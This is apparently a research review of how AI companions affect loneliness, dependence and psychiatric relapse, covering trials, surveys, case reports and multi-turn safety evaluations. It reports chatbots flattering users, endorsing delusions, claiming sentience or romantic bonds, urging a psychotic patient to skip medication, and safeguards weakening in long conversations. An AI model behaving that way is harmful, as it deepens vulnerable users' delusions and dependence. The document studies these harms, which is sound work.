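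In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent at the end than people who typed, and those who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics. But these comparisons adjusted for daily chat time, which depended on the assigned group. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people who typed averaged 4.4. Adjusting for something the assignment has changed can create differences between equal groups or hide real ones. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

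The trial's other main finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. These correlations were weak, and the strongest was with dependence. Participants chose how long to chat, with averages from one minute a day to nearly 28, so something else could have affected both their use and their scores. For example, a woman whose relationship breaks up in the second week may be lonelier by the fourth and may also chat more because of it. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start of the month would not correct for this.

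Loneliness and socialising also both fell slightly across the whole sample. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there were no non-users to compare them with, and the time of year could explain both changes.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial had a control group that did not use a chatbot, and it is the only one of the four to test an app sold as a companion. Half of the participants chatted with Replika about anything they liked, while the others played Wordle and similar word games. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships.

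With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. It would detect a true effect of d = 0.20, the size of the satisfaction result for sycophancy, only about a quarter of the time. The researchers also compared the 31 Replika users they classed as psychologically vulnerable with the other 47. They found no difference in how much the two groups thought Replika had affected their social lives, but a comparison this small could miss quite a large difference.

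The Replika group scored higher on wanting company after one week (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a 5-point scale) and after two weeks, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a stronger desire to connect with other people. Participants answered whether they wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so the higher scores could equally mean that the Replika group felt a lack of company or support.

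People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had helped their relationships more. However, this perception was not randomly assigned, and their scores on the separate measure of social health showed no such benefit.

Other trials have found benefits. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which students given a wellness-oriented companion ended up less lonely and in better emotional health than students without one. In another study, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person did, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. Whether a chatbot appears helpful can therefore depend on what it is compared with.

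### Whether people turn to AI instead of each other

The clearest changes in these trials are in whom people say they want to talk to. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants at the end of each week how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. People still favoured friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). The effect seemed to depend on participants feeling understood and finding the conversations helpful. Feeling more certain of their own views did not explain it.

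*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift after 28 days of talking to ChatGPT. Participants said before and after this period whether they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| Assigned topic | Change in preference for a human | Change in preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
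| Non-personal | Negligible | Negligible |

These are the same 981 people who took part in the trial by Fang and colleagues, so the result is a further analysis, not a replication. It still adds evidence because the researchers assigned the topics at random. If a change of season or growing familiarity with ChatGPT had caused the shift, the shift should also have appeared among people who discussed history and technology.

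Shi and colleagues argue that people are pleasantly surprised by the support they get from AI and so go back for more. One of the three versions of ChatGPT in the trial was set up to be more emotionally engaging, so it is not quite right to stress, as they do, that the shift happened with an ordinary assistant and "no special emotional design". But the topic of conversation still seems to have mattered, and it can change without the user choosing a companion app, as when someone drifts from asking about a work email to complaining about her boss.

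People may not act on the preferences they state. Four weeks after their trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued their assigned activity. Only 14 of the 65 respondents in the Replika group had, compared with 40 of the 65 in the word-game group. Whatever attachment people had formed to the chatbot in three weeks, most stopped using it once they were no longer paid. Similarly, participants in the sycophancy trial who had become more inclined to ask AI for advice kept seeing their friends and family as much as before.

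People also tend to choose a chatbot that agrees with them when they can. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots and found that 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Trials need random assignment to find out what effect a chatbot's style has, but this means they include many people who would never have picked the chatbot they were given.

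### How far the trials are from long-term use

Exposure was small in all four trials. In the trials with daily or weekday sessions, someone who did what the researchers asked would have spent between two and four hours with the chatbot in total. That is far below the 35 hours a week that counted as high contact in the London studies of EE. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is unknown whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years. Researchers have followed companion users for longer, as in the year-long survey of Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), but without assigning anyone to a chatbot.

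The chats were also artificial. Participants were paid for them, often had to follow a list of topics, and started with a chatbot they had not chosen or named. Most had little experience of companions, and 72% of those in the trial by Fang and colleagues had never used a companion chatbot. The artificial setup may matter less for people who already have a companion, since the companion users in the study by Hwang and colleagues began to see a plain chatbot as more like their own companion in the third week. But if an assigned chatbot takes three weeks to start feeling like a companion, these trials stopped at about the point where long-term effects might begin.

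The biggest gap in these trials is that they recruited from the general population, mostly through the survey site Prolific, and did not look for people with a history of serious mental illness. If only vulnerable people are at risk, as the diathesis-stress model implies, an average across mostly healthy people can hide serious harm to a few. Suppose a warm chatbot lowered the emotional health of 2% of its users by one standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else. The average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, well inside the interval that Kirk and colleagues found for emotional health.

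Ibrahim and colleagues found that the main effects of sycophancy in their three-week trial were no stronger in people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. None of these is the kind of vulnerability that predicts psychosis or severe depression.

None of the trials measured relapse, and their outcomes came almost entirely from questionnaires. A participant who went into hospital in the third week would probably have appeared in the results only as a dropout.

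## Is long-term use linked to lower well-being or to psychiatric relapse?

Surveys have followed chatbot users for about a year, much longer than the trials. They can show that heavier use and lower well-being are correlated, but determining which leads to the other is much harder.

### A year on Character.AI

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to invented characters, such as a hero, a boyfriend or a therapist. In *Living with AI Companions*, Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 of its American users, and 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Half of the original group had already used the app for more than a year, so they had far more exposure than anyone in the trials.

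The researchers measured use in three ways. Interaction intensity combined daily chatting time with how attached people felt and how much the app was part of their routine. Companionship use was how far people treated the chatbots as company, based on either their own answers or their descriptions of the relationship. Self-disclosure was how easily they shared personal matters. For well-being, the researchers averaged answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

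People who used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more for company and confide in it more a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for whether company had been their main reason for using it. But none of the three measures of use at the start had a significant direct link with well-being a year later. The link that Zhang and colleagues report is an indirect effect through use at the second survey.

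An indirect effect is the product of two links. The first is between early and later use, and the second is between later use and later well-being among people with the same early use and early well-being. For interaction intensity, the links were 0.42 and -0.08, so the indirect effect was about -0.03.

| Measure of use | Early use to later use | Later use to later well-being | Indirect effect | Direct link from early use to later well-being |
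|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | 0.42 | -0.08 | -0.03 | -0.03 (not significant) |
| Companionship, from descriptions | 0.28 | -0.06 | -0.02 | -0.03 (not significant) |
| Companionship, from own answers | 0.23 | -0.06 | -0.01 (not significant) | -0.03 (not significant) |
| Self-disclosure | 0.29 | -0.07 | -0.02 | -0.04 (not significant) |

These effects are very small. Someone whose initial use was one standard deviation more intense than average would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later through this indirect effect, or about 0.04 points on the 7-point scale. Initial well-being predicted well-being a year later far more strongly (0.75). When the researchers excluded the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, the indirect effects for intensity and self-disclosure doubled or tripled to -0.06, which is still small.

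### Which came first?

The size matters less than when the measurements were taken. The second link is a correlation between later use and later well-being, both measured in the same survey on the same day.

If a woman loses her job in November, becomes miserable and starts talking to an AI character every evening, she will report heavy use and low well-being in December, even though her misery came before the heavy use. As in the month-long ChatGPT trial, adjusting for how she felt at the start would not correct for this.

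Zhang and colleagues tried to deal with the timing by simulating how much people might have used the app between the two surveys. They blended each person's early and later use in different proportions, added random error, and reran the analysis. The link with well-being stayed negative throughout, but it weakened as they gave more weight to early use. That could mean the effect of chatting fades over the months, or that unhappy people were turning to the app around the time of the second survey.

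The same problem affects their explanation for the lower well-being. People who used the app more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers see this as a sign that chatbots displace human company, but they asked about time with other people only at the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. The heavier users could equally have been people who already saw few others before they started using the app.

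Time with other people does not account for most of the link either, although the paper's abstract suggests that it does. For interaction intensity, the part of the link that ran through in-person contact was -0.02, and the rest was -0.06. The larger part was not statistically significant, but that does not mean it is zero.

### Who came back

Of the original participants, 62.9% did not take the second survey. Most of them had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, so the researchers could not reach them. More than 90% of the roughly 480 people still on the site took part again.

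Users who returned for the second survey had been less happy and had used the app less intensively at the start than those who did not return, and they were more often single. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second average leaves out many of the happier users, so the difference does not show that users became less satisfied.

The researchers corrected for this by estimating how likely each person was to return and adjusting the results. The adjustment can only account for differences that they measured or that follow the pattern their method assumes. If people left Prolific because they had recovered from a bad year or become seriously ill, an adjustment based on their first survey could not fully capture what happened to them.

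### Does loneliness lead to companion use, or the other way round?

More frequent surveys help show whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot for social purposes in the previous four months. Social purposes included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company, so many of these users may not have thought of the chatbot as a companion.

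The researchers surveyed people in spring and again four months later, in summer, so they could test whether loneliness predicted later chatbot use, and vice versa. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, people who felt more isolated in spring used chatbots more in summer, and people who used chatbots more in spring felt more isolated in summer. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected in spring used chatbots more in summer, but chatbot use in spring did not significantly predict feeling less connected in summer.

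The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger, because it held for both measures. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn explains the difference by saying that feelings of isolation can shift within months, whereas people's sense of how connected they are is closer to a lasting self-image. That is plausible, but a single question is also a noisy measure, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

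Establishing which came first does not rule out a common cause either. The researchers asked about events such as a breakup, a move or a new baby. Breakups are an unlikely explanation for the link, because they were followed by less social connection but not by more chatbot use. But a slowly worsening depression is not this kind of event, and it could make someone chat more in March and feel isolated in July even if the chatting had no effect.

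Other surveys give mixed results. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes three surveys of students over a short period. Feeling supported by a chatbot at the second survey predicted less loneliness at the third. It also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which in turn predicted more loneliness. Chatbot support may therefore ease loneliness in the short term while making students more nervous about people who could help them later, but the study was too short to test this. A more demanding analysis, meant to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, did not produce a result.

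If loneliness and use each increase the other, as illness and criticism may do in families, even weak effects could matter over several years. Nobody has followed users for long enough to see whether this happens or whether most people lose interest, as a quarter of the returning Character.AI users had done.

### A relapse after resuming chatbot use

Lower well-being is very different from relapse, the outcome that made EE important, and none of these surveys measured relapse. The closest evidence comes from doctors' reports on individual patients.

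*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a stimulant. She had never been psychotic. After 36 hours on call without sleep, she began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, to find out whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT at first told her that it could not replace him and that a full copy of his mind was impossible. She kept pressing it through another sleepless night, and it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

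An antipsychotic cleared the delusions, and she went home after a week. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred and had long conversations with it about a relationship. Three months after the first episode, after sleeping little because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, resumed the antipsychotic and recovered within days.

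She relapsed during heavy chatbot use, but the relapse has at least three other possible explanations: she had lost sleep, was taking a stimulant again and had stopped the drug that had worked. Pierre and colleagues concluded from the chat logs that ChatGPT had helped her delusions to form in the first episode. They were less sure about the second, which arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. They thought this supported the possibility that the chatbot's role was coincidental. By then she had been moved to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

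The two episodes show how measuring only the amount of use could mislead. A researcher who knew only that she had chatted for hours before each admission would have blamed the chatbot for both. The logs supported that conclusion for the first episode but provided little support for it in the second.

A companion may also affect relapse by influencing whether a user takes medication. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man in his first episode of psychosis who had barely improved after six weeks of tablets. He spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, "the only person that understands me". Noah agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to monthly injections, explained how chatbots work, and agreed a plan with him to delete the chat history, limit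 his use and join a support group. Over about three months he became less convinced of his delusions. Because these changes were made together, his improvement cannot show how much harm Noah had done, and the injections alone might explain it.

The chatbot seemed kind and understanding to this patient, so Noah's replies are a real example of the harmful agreement that an EE rating would probably miss.

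Some cases have physical causes that are hard to separate from the chatbot's influence. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot in the three months before she became psychotic. Some of its replies suggested she had supernatural powers, but she also had a cold, a mild fever and a week of total insomnia. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania was diagnosed as drug-induced, although the chatbot had reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

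### More chatting at each relapse

In late 2025, Kim, An and colleagues asked members of the Korean Neuropsychiatric Association about their experiences with AI (*Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, 2026). Of the 408 who took part, 311 gave a usable answer to at least one open question. One of them wrote that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed, and suggested that monitoring these conversations might make it possible to predict relapse.

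This is one psychiatrist's impression, and the psychiatrist does not say how many patients were involved or whether the extra chatting began before the symptoms did. A patient who is becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, so a relapse could easily cause the chatting. Even then, the chatting could be a useful warning sign, for example if a patient's messages doubled a week before other symptoms appeared. But if the chatting were only an effect of the relapse, making the patient chat less would not help prevent it.

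Other answers described both harm and benefit. One patient overdosed after ChatGPT said that a dose of medication was not high. Another came to the clinic on a chatbot's advice, and a third, who was socially isolated, felt less alone. Kim and colleagues found that psychiatrists tended to describe light or limited use as helpful and intense use as harmful. This may be because intense use harms patients, or because the sickest patients use chatbots most intensely.

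### How common is chatbot-related psychosis?

John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a surge in patients when the press began to report on "AI psychosis". In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, he says that the surge never happened at his clinic and that chatbots very rarely cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a case. Torous and two colleagues distinguish four roles a chatbot can play. As a catalyst, it triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it. As an amplifier, it worsens existing symptoms. As a co-author, it helps develop a story that leads the user towards dangerous action. As an object, it is merely what the delusion is about, as a television might be. Only the amplifier role closely matches what EE researchers studied, which was how surroundings affect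 people who are already ill.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, is more worried. His team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients whose use seemed to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says the search missed many cases because it could find only those that staff had written down. The number of such notes rose over time, probably partly because staff were paying more attention to chatbots.

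*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of records so far. It covered the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. In 28 of them (0.013%), a chatbot appeared to have worsened the symptoms of a psychotic disorder. That count excludes another 28 patients who had delusions featuring AI but whose notes did not mention that they had used a chatbot.

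The researchers classed 18 of the 28 cases as amplifier, six as object and three as catalyst. This supports Torous's view that chatbots seldom start psychosis in healthy people. It also fits Østergaard's concern, which is mainly about people who are already ill. Torous and Østergaard disagree more about how many cases go unrecorded. Bergson and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask every new patient about chatbot use, which would settle much of this disagreement.

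Their figures are less informative about relapse. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, so at most 11 could have been relapsing, and some of those may never have recovered from an earlier episode. The high share of first episodes may mean that people are most vulnerable to a chatbot early in the illness. It may also arise because staff ask new patients more about their recent habits.

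Bergson and colleagues consider their estimate consistent with OpenAI's finding that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. But OpenAI counted users with these signs whatever the cause, while the hospital figure includes only patients whose doctors noted that a chatbot had made them worse. OpenAI's figure is also five times as large and covers one week instead of more than three years.

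Journalists have found many more cases by asking clinicians. *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots* reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told The New York Times about problems that chatbots had caused or worsened, and that over 30 described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts. These accounts show that such emergencies occur in many places, but we cannot calculate a rate from them because nobody knows how many patients these clinicians saw or how many other clinicians had nothing to report.

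Even an accurate count of cases would not show whether chatbots raise the risk of relapse, because it would not include patients who stayed well. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients who relapse had been using a chatbot. That would suggest a link if only 10 of every 100 patients who stayed well had used one, but not if 30 had. No known study has followed patients after an episode of psychosis and compared relapse rates between chatbot users and non-users.

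### Why amount of use cannot stand in for climate

A study of that kind would still not show whether the tone of the messages mattered. The London studies linked contact time to relapse only in high-EE households, so 35 hours a week with a hostile father may carry a different risk from 35 hours with a calm sister.

Suppose two men each chat with a companion for an hour every night. One companion encourages its user to ring his friends, while the other pleads with its user to stay. If the first man's well-being rises by as much as the second man's falls, a study that measured only hours of use would find no average effect, even though both companions had affected their users. The small average effects found on Character.AI could hide differences like this, or there may be no such differences.

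None of the measures in the year-long surveys would reveal the conversational climate. Folk and Dunn asked how often people used chatbots socially. The intensity scale in *Living with AI Companions* measures users' attachment, such as whether they would be sorry to lose their chatbots, not how the chatbots behave. Zhang and colleagues suggest that harm may come from patterns of conversation in which no single exchange is harmful. Their results are compatible with this, but they had no conversations from the follow-up year to test it on. They also could not tell whether Character.AI had altered its models during that year, which could have changed the climate for every user at once.

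Emotional dependence on a companion may matter separately from how much people use it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, and that the difference was larger among people with few human contacts. Among users, those more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for how often they used it. A single survey cannot show whether the companion's messages encouraged this dependence.

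The hospital records give somewhat more information about the content of conversations, since staff sometimes noted that a chatbot had agreed with a delusion. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. But more than half of the study period also came after that date, and chatbots were becoming more popular throughout. A doctor's note about what a patient remembers of a chatbot is also a poor substitute for the messages.

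Researchers can obtain users' chat histories. For *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, an earlier study of Character.AI by Zhang's group, 237 users donated theirs through a browser extension that let them remove sensitive passages first. The researchers used language models to sort the conversations by topic and score how much users revealed about themselves, but did not rate how warm, critical, clinging or agreeable the chatbots were. The donors were less happy and more inclined to confide in chatbots than other participants, so a climate rating based on their logs might not apply to the typical user's conversations.

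## Do single-turn safety tests miss harms that build up?

Safety testers rarely have months of a user's messages, and many rely on single-turn tests. Critics argue that these tests miss the harm an AI companion is most likely to do.

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "interaction harms" for problems that develop through repeated exchanges, such as emotional dependence, manipulation and overreliance. It gives the hypothetical example of a student who talks to a companion every day for months. Each reply passes a standard safety test, but the companion gradually changes how the student makes decisions and whom the student depends on.

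Ibrahim and colleagues find three faults in most current tests. First, the tests examine isolated replies, although small effects can add up and some behaviours appear only after several turns. Second, they assume a typical user, although models adapt to the person they are talking to. Third, they measure what a model writes rather than how it affects the reader, so a rater can label a message manipulative without knowing whether it would manipulate anyone. The researchers would still keep inexpensive tests. Once experiments with people have shown that a behaviour causes harm, testers could go back to looking for it in single replies.

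Morrin (2026) makes a similar case in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, published in a psychiatric journal. Many mental health tests of chatbots last one to five turns and score only the last reply, whereas harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin wants testers to score the whole dialogue and report when a chatbot first confirms a delusion, how long it keeps doing so and when it first suggests getting help. Morrin also wants them to check short tests against much longer conversations, and to ask people how certain they feel after a chat and how they slept that night, because two people can write the same words in very different states of mind.

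Morrin supports this with cases such as that of a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, which had allegedly given him instructions. A single-turn test would mark such a reply as dangerous if the model produced it, but a model may refuse in a fresh conversation and comply after thousands of messages.

### Warning signs in one message or spread out

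A single-turn test can also mislead because it puts all the relevant information into one message. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether chatbots detect distress that a user reveals bit by bit. They worked with three mental health support workers on nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, the user asks for help with everyday matters, such as answering a friend or cooking with pasta and an egg, and mentions five warning signs in passing. None of the signs indicates a crisis by itself, but together they are worrying.

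In one version of each scenario, the user mentioned all five signs in a single message at the 21st exchange, and in the other, the user spread them over the conversation. The support workers had decided beforehand what a good reply would do in each case, from gently suggesting support to pausing the everyday task and dealing with the concern.

The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models. Four of them (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) met the support workers' standard 26–59% of the time when the signs appeared together, but only 3–6% when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better, at 68–97% and 59–87%. Other professionals might have set a different standard, which would change these percentages but probably not remove so large a gap.

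Both versions of the conversation lasted 21 exchanges, so the gap comes from scattering the signs, not from added length. The four weaker models may have failed to connect the signs rather than become less careful as the conversation went on. With a companion, the signs could appear weeks apart, such as poor sleep in March and skipped meals in April, and the companion could connect them only if its software had saved both.

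Single-turn tests can underestimate or overestimate how safely a model behaves in conversation. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment in which three assistants received the same messages about suicide risk in three formats. The assistants intervened appropriately in 50.0% of cases when the messages arrived as a five-turn conversation, compared with 41.7% when they saw each message separately and 87.5% when one prompt combined them.

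*SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test for chatbots that adolescents use, also cites work by Kalinich and colleagues suggesting that models become less accurate at detecting suicidal thoughts as a conversation gets longer. Kalinich's team inserted statements into real psychotherapy transcripts after 0 to 200 turns, but therapists behave differently from chatbots.

### Replaying real conversations

The most realistic tests use the chat logs of people who came to harm. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. A team that included a psychiatrist read the logs and listed behaviours by users and chatbots. After several rounds of trial labelling, they cut 53 candidates to 28 codes, each with a definition and examples. A language model then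 applied the codes to every message.

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Chatbots may get worse as conversations grow, or people may keep talking when a chatbot expresses romantic interest, and it isn't possible to distinguish these explanations from the logs alone.

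In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned the logs into a test that can partly separate them. They kept 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 people's logs, all showing the original chatbot clearly engaging in one of the behaviours they wanted to test.

The tested model receives the start of an excerpt, up to a message from the user, and writes the next reply. A model judge scores this reply, and the researchers discard it. They then give the model the real conversation up to the user's next message, including the original chatbot's reply, and repeat the process until the excerpt ends. The model therefore replies to every message the user sent, but its replies never affect what the user writes next.

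The judge looks for 16 chatbot behaviours from the earlier study, in five groups:

- Sycophancy, such as telling users that their ideas have grand significance.
- Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.
- Relationship behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming a unique connection.
- Facilitating self-harm or violence.
- Discouraging self-harm or violence, which is what a safe model should do.

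The judge scores each reply from 0 to 10 for each behaviour, and a cut-off converts that score to a yes or no. A model's result is the percentage of its replies that show the behaviour.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims a unique connection | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 50.6% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 25.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 13.4% | 30.0% |
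| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 12.0% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 6.9% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 0.9% | 70.0% |

These rates do not apply to ordinary chats, because the researchers picked excerpts in which something had gone wrong. The selection also explains why GPT-4o seems so much safer than the original chatbots, even though it wrote about 64% of the original replies. When a model is retested on its worst replies, the new ones will usually be better. The researchers suspect that the replay also left out things that had made the original conversations worse, such as ChatGPT's memory of other conversations.

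### What a longer history changed

To test the effect of context length, Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, the safest model in the table, up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each excerpt. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies without the earlier messages and in 41.1% with 350 of them.

Some of the replies scored as failures may be harmless. The judge scored every reply in an excerpt, and a chatbot that has just urged someone to call a crisis line does not need to repeat that advice in the next message. The evidence for the increase is also thin, since it comes from 40 excerpts involving six people.

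The two percentages also come from slightly different sets of excerpts, because the researchers had to exclude excerpts with fewer than 350 preceding messages from the longer test. If the longest conversations were also the most troubled, the failure rate could have risen even with no effect from context length. The researchers made comparisons using a constant set of excerpts for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

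They also estimated how each additional 100 messages affected all five groups of behaviour, adjusting for how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way earlier in the conversation. Without that adjustment, GPT-5.4 might appear to get worse as the conversation got longer when it was only imitating the declarations of love it had been shown.

| Behaviour of GPT-5.4 | Change for every 100 additional messages |
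|---|---|
| Relationship behaviour | Up about 6 percentage points |
| Delusional behaviour | Up about 4 percentage points |
| Discouraging harm | Down about 4 percentage points |
| Sycophancy | No detectable change |
| Facilitating harm | No detectable change |

The sycophancy result matters because companion users complain far more about excessive agreement than about unkindness. If sycophancy does not increase with conversation length, a short test may measure it nearly as well as a long one, at least in this model. GPT-5.4 facilitated harm in under 1% of replies, which left the researchers little to measure.

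These estimates apply to a few hundred messages and cannot be extended to months of use. GPT-5.4 started out showing relationship behaviour in 11.1% of replies, so a steady rise of six points per 100 messages would pass 100% after about 1,500 messages. The rise must slow down before then, but nobody knows when. Someone who chats with a companion three times a week could receive 1,500 messages within six months.

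### The limits of replay

Replay uses a conversation set in advance, including the chatbot's messages. In a real chat, GPT-5.4 might have disagreed with the user at the third message, and the conversation might never have reached the delusions at message 300. The test shows how a model behaves when it joins a conversation that another chatbot has already led astray. This can happen when a company replaces the model behind a companion and keeps the history, but most conversations don't begin this way.

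The replay also sends the whole history to the model, but a companion's software may send only recent messages and some saved notes. Moore and colleagues did not test such memory systems. A summary that reads "User is on a spiritual mission" could do either more or less damage than the original 300 messages.

The same model may behave differently in an app than in researchers' tests. Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets their programs send text directly to the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that people talk to chatbots through apps and websites, which researchers almost never test. It compares API and app behavior in 56 conversations of 20 turns.

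### Does the choice of model matter more than length?

In the replay test, the differences between models were much larger than the effect of a longer history. Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions in 62.3% of replies and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. Adding 100 messages to the history changed GPT-5.4's delusional behaviour by about four points.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) also found that the choice of model mattered most. The researchers ran 4,200 conversations of 16 turns between simulated users and six models. Each simulated user was a language model playing a person with one of 30 profiles, which the team based on 40 reported cases. Each user began by chatting casually, became distressed, and in the last four turns spoke of harming themselves or someone else. In some conversations the user also held a delusion, for example that the AI was sentient. The researchers paired each of these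 with a conversation that had the same distress but no delusion.

When users were delusional, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models in 53–61%. Delusions also made some models less likely to suggest help. In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B suggested help at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one. It still recognised the distress when the researchers asked it to assess the user.

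Aquilina and colleagues report that "trajectory effects are negligible", but this does not contradict the case for long tests. They use "trajectory" to mean how quickly a user's distress grows, for instance whether the user stays mildly upset for two turns or eight. Every conversation had 16 turns, so the finding does not show whether models get worse in longer conversations.

Another of their results suggests that something does build up. In the conversations with delusions, the longer a model accepted the user's false premises, the less it suggested help (r = -0.44). In conversations without delusions, the correlation was slightly positive (r = 0.26). Suppose a woman tells her companion that it has chosen her for a mission. It asks what the mission involves, then whom she has told, then how she is preparing. When she announces that she will stop eating to purify herself, the companion can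 object only by going against all its earlier replies. The researchers call this accumulation "narrative debt" and present it as a hypothesis. Part of the correlation may arise because the models that accept delusions most readily also seldom suggest help.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, directly tested the effect of earlier conversation. They gave five models a simulated conversation with someone who comes to believe the world is a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, they tested each model at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk and lowest safety scores, and the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better.

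*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes this study as showing that accumulated context "differentiates" models, which is narrower than claiming that context makes them all worse. It also notes that the study covered only five models and used a script that adapted as it went along.

Developers can also reduce this problem. Morrin describes a 40-turn test of responses to suicide and self-harm that OpenAI published in October 2025. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version stayed more stable. A single-turn test could have missed both the decline and most of the improvement.

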